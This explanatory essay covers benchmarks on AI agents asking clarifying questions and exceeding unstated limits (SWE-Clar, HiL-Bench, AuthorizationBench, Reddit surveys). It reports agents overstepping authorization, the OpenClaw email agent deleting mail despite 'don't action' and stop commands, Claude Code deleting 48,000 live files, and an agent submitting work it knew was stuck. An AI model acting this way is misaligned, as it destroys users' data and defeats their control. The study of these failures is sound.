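The user often doesn't know which details the assistant needs to be told. Suppose a job has 20 details, and the assistant would get 18 of them right without being told. If each detail takes half a minute to write down, a full instruction takes the user 10 minutes, most of it spent on things the assistant would have done anyway. If the assistant can identify the two doubtful details and she needs a minute to answer each question, asking takes her only 2 minutes. But if it can't tell which details are doubtful and asks about all 20, she spends 20 minutes answering. Asking leaves the assistant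 to find the gaps in the instruction, so it saves effort only if the assistant is good at finding them.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse coding agents do when they have to ask for missing details. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client as many questions as it liked before writing any code. It then had to finish the software alone. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks passed every test.

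| Model | No contact with the client | Questions before starting | Full requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap between having no contact and having the full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 tasks when it could ask questions. When the client had fully explained a requirement that was missing from the request, the models described it wrongly only 3% to 6% of the time. Outright misunderstanding therefore explains little of the remaining gap, and the models probably failed to get some of the information they needed from the client.

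The simulated client knew every requirement, and a second model checked its answers. *RealSWE* (2026) notes that users aren't always sure what they want, so real clients may be less helpful.

Questions also use up attention that other tasks may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one person. An agent can search for a missing fact, which leaves the person free to help the others, but after each failed search the next one is no more likely to succeed, and often less likely. It can also ask the person and do other work while it waits. An assistant that needs to know which server holds the accounts should therefore probably look through the settings first, and ask the manager if it finds nothing after a few attempts.

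### Gaps the listener doesn't notice

The formula for the value of a question uses the assistant's own probabilities. If the assistant is certain of a wrong interpretation, every question about it has an expected value of zero, because no answer it considers possible would change what it does. In the block game, a player who is 90% sure of a guess expects 8 points and doesn't ask, but if the speaker is Lisa, the guess loses 3.3 points on average.

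Sometimes the assistant has to start work before it can see that anything is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, give the example of a request to count "quick pit stops" in a database of motor races. An agent may reasonably expect the database to define "quick" and discover only after looking through it that it doesn't.

They created 300 database and coding tasks, most with three to five gaps of this kind, where information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated person questions at any time. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. So an agent told to ask all its questions before starting would have missed most of the gaps.

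The next table compares agents that received all the missing information with agents that had to ask for it. A task counts as passed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: had to ask | Coding tasks: full information | Coding tasks: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
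| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These tasks are less forgiving than ordinary work. The researchers kept only those that agents could rarely pass without asking questions, and an agent failed if it left even one gap unresolved.

The two GPT models usually didn't notice the gap and worked confidently from a wrong belief, while Claude more often noticed it but didn't act. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. GPT-5.1 and Gemini did something similar in the block game, where they gave Lisa's instructions lower ratings but didn't ask her more questions.

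Some earlier models barely distinguished complete instructions from incomplete ones. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 500 descriptions of software faults, either in full or with most of the detail removed. Even when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about 93% of the complete descriptions and 94% of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was far better at telling them apart, asking questions about 3% of the complete descriptions and 82% of the incomplete ones. When the researchers made it ask about incomplete descriptions, its success rate was 89% of what it achieved with complete ones. It usually read the code first and then asked about four questions. Qwen 3 Coder, when made to ask, asked about six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

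Telling a model to ask more questions is therefore an unreliable remedy. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to help. They trained a model separately on when to ask and how to ask, rewarding questions whose answers made the correct response more likely. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned a general ability to recognise missing information.

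Another approach is to have one agent look for missing information while another writes the code. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried this in *Ask or Assume?* and report that their system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. But *CONTRA* (2026) finds that this method still often misses necessary questions. Its own method collects many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. It found the right questions more reliably than three other methods with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

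Better questions may do little to stop agents from breaking constraints on how they do a task. *AM-Bench* estimates that when the goal is unclear, answers to agents' questions would raise their success rate by an average of 15.3 percentage points, mainly by helping them finish the work, but would do much less to prevent these violations.

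## AI agents that exceed their instructions: limits the user did not state or the agent lost

An instruction has to describe the result the user wants, but it seldom lists what the agent must leave alone. When an office manager says "Delete the old backups on the laptop", she takes for granted that the assistant won't touch her photographs, change her passwords or write to her colleagues. Nobody could list every such limit. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, consider such omissions unavoidable with AI agents. A user who delegates a task in a short request also leaves the agent many decisions about how to do it.

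Small risks add up here, as they do when a prompt omits requirements. If the assistant has a 99.9% chance of respecting each of 1,000 unstated limits, and the risks are independent, it has a 37% chance of respecting them all.

An extra sentence in an instruction can be worth writing even if it prevents only one unlikely mistake. If there is a one in 1,000 chance of losing a folder that took 100 hours to make, the expected loss is six minutes of work, while a sentence that prevents it takes ten seconds to write.

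In conventional software, an administrator decides in advance which folders each account can open. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents receive much of their authority in ordinary language, which doesn't set limits as precisely. An agent may be able to delete a file without having the user's permission to do so.

### How often agents overstep in tests

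Zhang and colleagues built a test called AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. In the test version of one case, a user wanted an agent to find out why some code would not compile, and to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, although the user had authorised it only to read the forum and not to post there.

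The researchers turned each case into a task, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation to create 242 more, for a total of 286. Each task lists the actions that count as overstepping. The agent could always finish without taking any of these actions, but nothing technical prevented it from taking them. It could also contact a simulated user, who refused any forbidden action the agent proposed but never volunteered a warning. While building the tasks, the researchers had a language model check that nothing the agent could read revealed the limit. The test therefore mainly measures how well agents infer unstated limits.

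The experiment covered four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools and manage its conversation. The 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs in total, and agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. Rates by configuration ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Completed the task |
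|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more, and made almost no difference overall.

Agents overstepped their limits about as often in runs they completed (19.1%) as in runs they didn't (19.7%), and across the 24 configurations the correlation between the two rates was zero. In one unfinished run, the user had asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target in its workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file there, and was still exploring when it reached the step limit.

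Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That doesn't follow from their tests, because they built every task around a situation known to lead agents astray, and such situations may be less common in ordinary work. But they may also have missed some oversteps, because they counted only the actions listed for each task.

The risk also varies by task. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, about 47% of these sets of three runs would include at least one overstep, but only 24.3% did. This suggests that an agent that oversteps on a task will often do so again on a repeat run.

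### Pressures in the wording and in the surroundings

Zhang and colleagues list 14 triggers that cause an agent to exceed a limit, five of which come from the user's own instructions or settings. The examples here are made up.

| Trigger in the wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague scope | "Tidy up the backups" doesn't establish which ones, or when to stop |
| Two possible readings | "The server backups" could be copies stored on the server or copies of the server |
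| An instruction that has expired | The manager once said to delete anything from the spare laptop, but she has started using it again |
| Goals that conflict | She wants 50 gigabytes freed and nothing from this year deleted, which is impossible |
| Permissions that conflict | Her settings require approval for every deletion, but today's message tells the assistant to go ahead |

The other nine triggers are in the environment. A long collection of documents may crowd out an early detail that set the limit, or something urgent may be beside the files the agent is working on. The permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The manual may describe how a system used to behave, or a colleague with no authority may argue that an extra step is reasonable. Two of the nine are malicious, and one of these is a forged approval planted in a file.

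Better wording can remove most of the triggers in the table. It helps less with the others, because the instruction may already be clear. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate rates for the two groups, so their results can't show how many oversteps a more careful instruction would have prevented. They also compared 87 pairs of tasks, with pressure from a malicious source in one task and a harmless source in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious trigger and 23.5% of runs with a harmless one, so guarding against attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

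People don't always agree on where an unstated limit lies. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of past shows. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier, and added a short memo. The human who checked this run thought the extra details exceeded the request, while the language model that judged the runs classified them as harmless context. A performer might have agreed with either judgment. The human's and the model's judgments matched on 97 of the 100 runs the human checked.

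An agent that is unsure can ask the user. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the rest. This difference doesn't prove that asking helped, since an agent may ask more when it is already being careful. Real users are also less patient and consistent than the simulated one. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked its first question only after it had first overstepped.

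### The email agent that stopped waiting for approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. According to Fortune (2026), she had already tried it for weeks on a test inbox. She told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails.

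The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her account on his blog and described her screenshots. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, whereas Fortune reports that it deleted the entire inbox.

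Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her rule disappeared in the process. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation outgrows that limit, the program replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. This adds a step to the chain from the image section:

what the user wants → her words → the compacted version → the agent's actions

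The data-processing inequality implies that no later step can restore what compaction removed unless the agent rereads the original message or asks Yue again. Yue would still have been relying on a rule that the agent no longer had, and nothing on her side showed that it was gone. In the hidden-object experiments, the listener could see more than the speaker, whereas here the agent, as the listener, had less information than Yue thought.

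Yue's own posts and screenshots show the rule and the deletions, but she inferred that compaction played a role. Her inference fits the agent's weeks of success on a smaller inbox, but the loss of an earlier instruction can't explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, which were only minutes old. Perhaps the program didn't pass those messages to the model until the current commands had finished.

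SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) also reports that when she asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply is weak evidence that the agent still had the rule before she asked, because her question repeated it.

The agent may instead have been following a leftover instruction to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier gone through the agent's instruction files and deleted every such line she could find, but she thought she might have missed one. A remaining line would have conflicted with her request to wait.

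If she is right about compaction, it could also have dropped a longer or firmer rule in the same message. Keeping the rule in a file that the program reloads after each compaction would have been safer. Withholding permission to delete emails would have been safer still, because that limit doesn't depend on what the model retains. The trial on the test inbox couldn't reveal the fault because it produced too little text to trigger compaction.

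### The copy that led to the real files

The second incident, in September 2026, involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, which is based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer asked the agent to refresh a duplicate copy (mirror) of a project on a Windows computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment.

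The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the copy in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the real project and deleted files there.

It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. By the developer's count, 7,332 belonged to the old copy and the other 48,218 were live project files. The deletion also damaged the folder that held the project's change history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

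All of this rests on the developer's account. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the post is no longer online.

None of these reports quotes an explicit order to leave the real files alone. The request to refresh a copy implied that limit, since someone who asks for a new copy doesn't expect to lose the original. That would have been enough to protect the real files if the copy had held only its own files.

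If the developer had added "and don't touch the real project", the agent might well have accepted that limit and still run the same script, because the files it was about to delete appeared to be inside the copy. The case resembles "the small candle", where the director's words were precise but picked out the wrong object from the listener's viewpoint. Saying "Some folders in the copy are links to the real ones" would have helped, but the developer could write that only by knowing about the links and realising that they mattered.

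The agent was better placed to find this out, because it could have checked the copy for links or listed the files before deleting them. A list of 55,550 files for a copy that held 7,332 should have looked wrong. The script made about 540 deletions a second, so the developer had no realistic chance to step in once it was running.

Limits set outside the conversation might also have contained the damage. Antipov mentions that Claude Code has a sandbox, which restricts the files its commands can reach, but that the sandbox doesn't work on Windows without an additional Linux system. A separate backup would have preserved the files whatever the agent did to the originals.

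### Which limits are worth stating

In the forum case, adding "Read the forum, but don't post anything" would probably have been enough. SmarterArticles describes another such case from *Overeager Coding Agents*, an earlier study by Yubin Qu and colleagues. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a clean-up job and removed every file it found, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system. "Keep anything that contains a password" would have covered that file, but the user would have had to remember it was there.

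Users also complain about agents that break rules the users did state. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. With help from GPT-5.1, they found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user hadn't expected, and sorted them into 23 categories, four of which concern limits.

| Complaint | Share of reports |
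|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

Complaints about work outside the task were about six times as common as complaints about too many questions. This ratio isn't a reliable measure of how often agents do each, because someone who has lost a day's work has more reason to post than someone who has answered a needless question. Like the 290 reports of mishandled files, the posts also leave out tasks that went smoothly, so they can't be used to calculate failure rates.

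Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 regular users of agents to test how well the Reddit posts reflect experience. Each participant read descriptions of five kinds of failure and reported whether they had experienced them. A failure's frequency on Reddit had practically no correlation (0.03) with the share of participants who had experienced it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so the survey's figures are rough. Participants rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5, which may help explain why so few people post about them.

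The same participants expected the most serious failures, such as taking a consequential step without asking, to be the hardest to notice. A user who never notices that an agent overstepped can't add the missing limit next time. After throwing away an agent's changes and redoing the work by hand, one participant began to state what each task did and did not cover. That participant also stopped relying on the agent's summary and now checks every change it makes.
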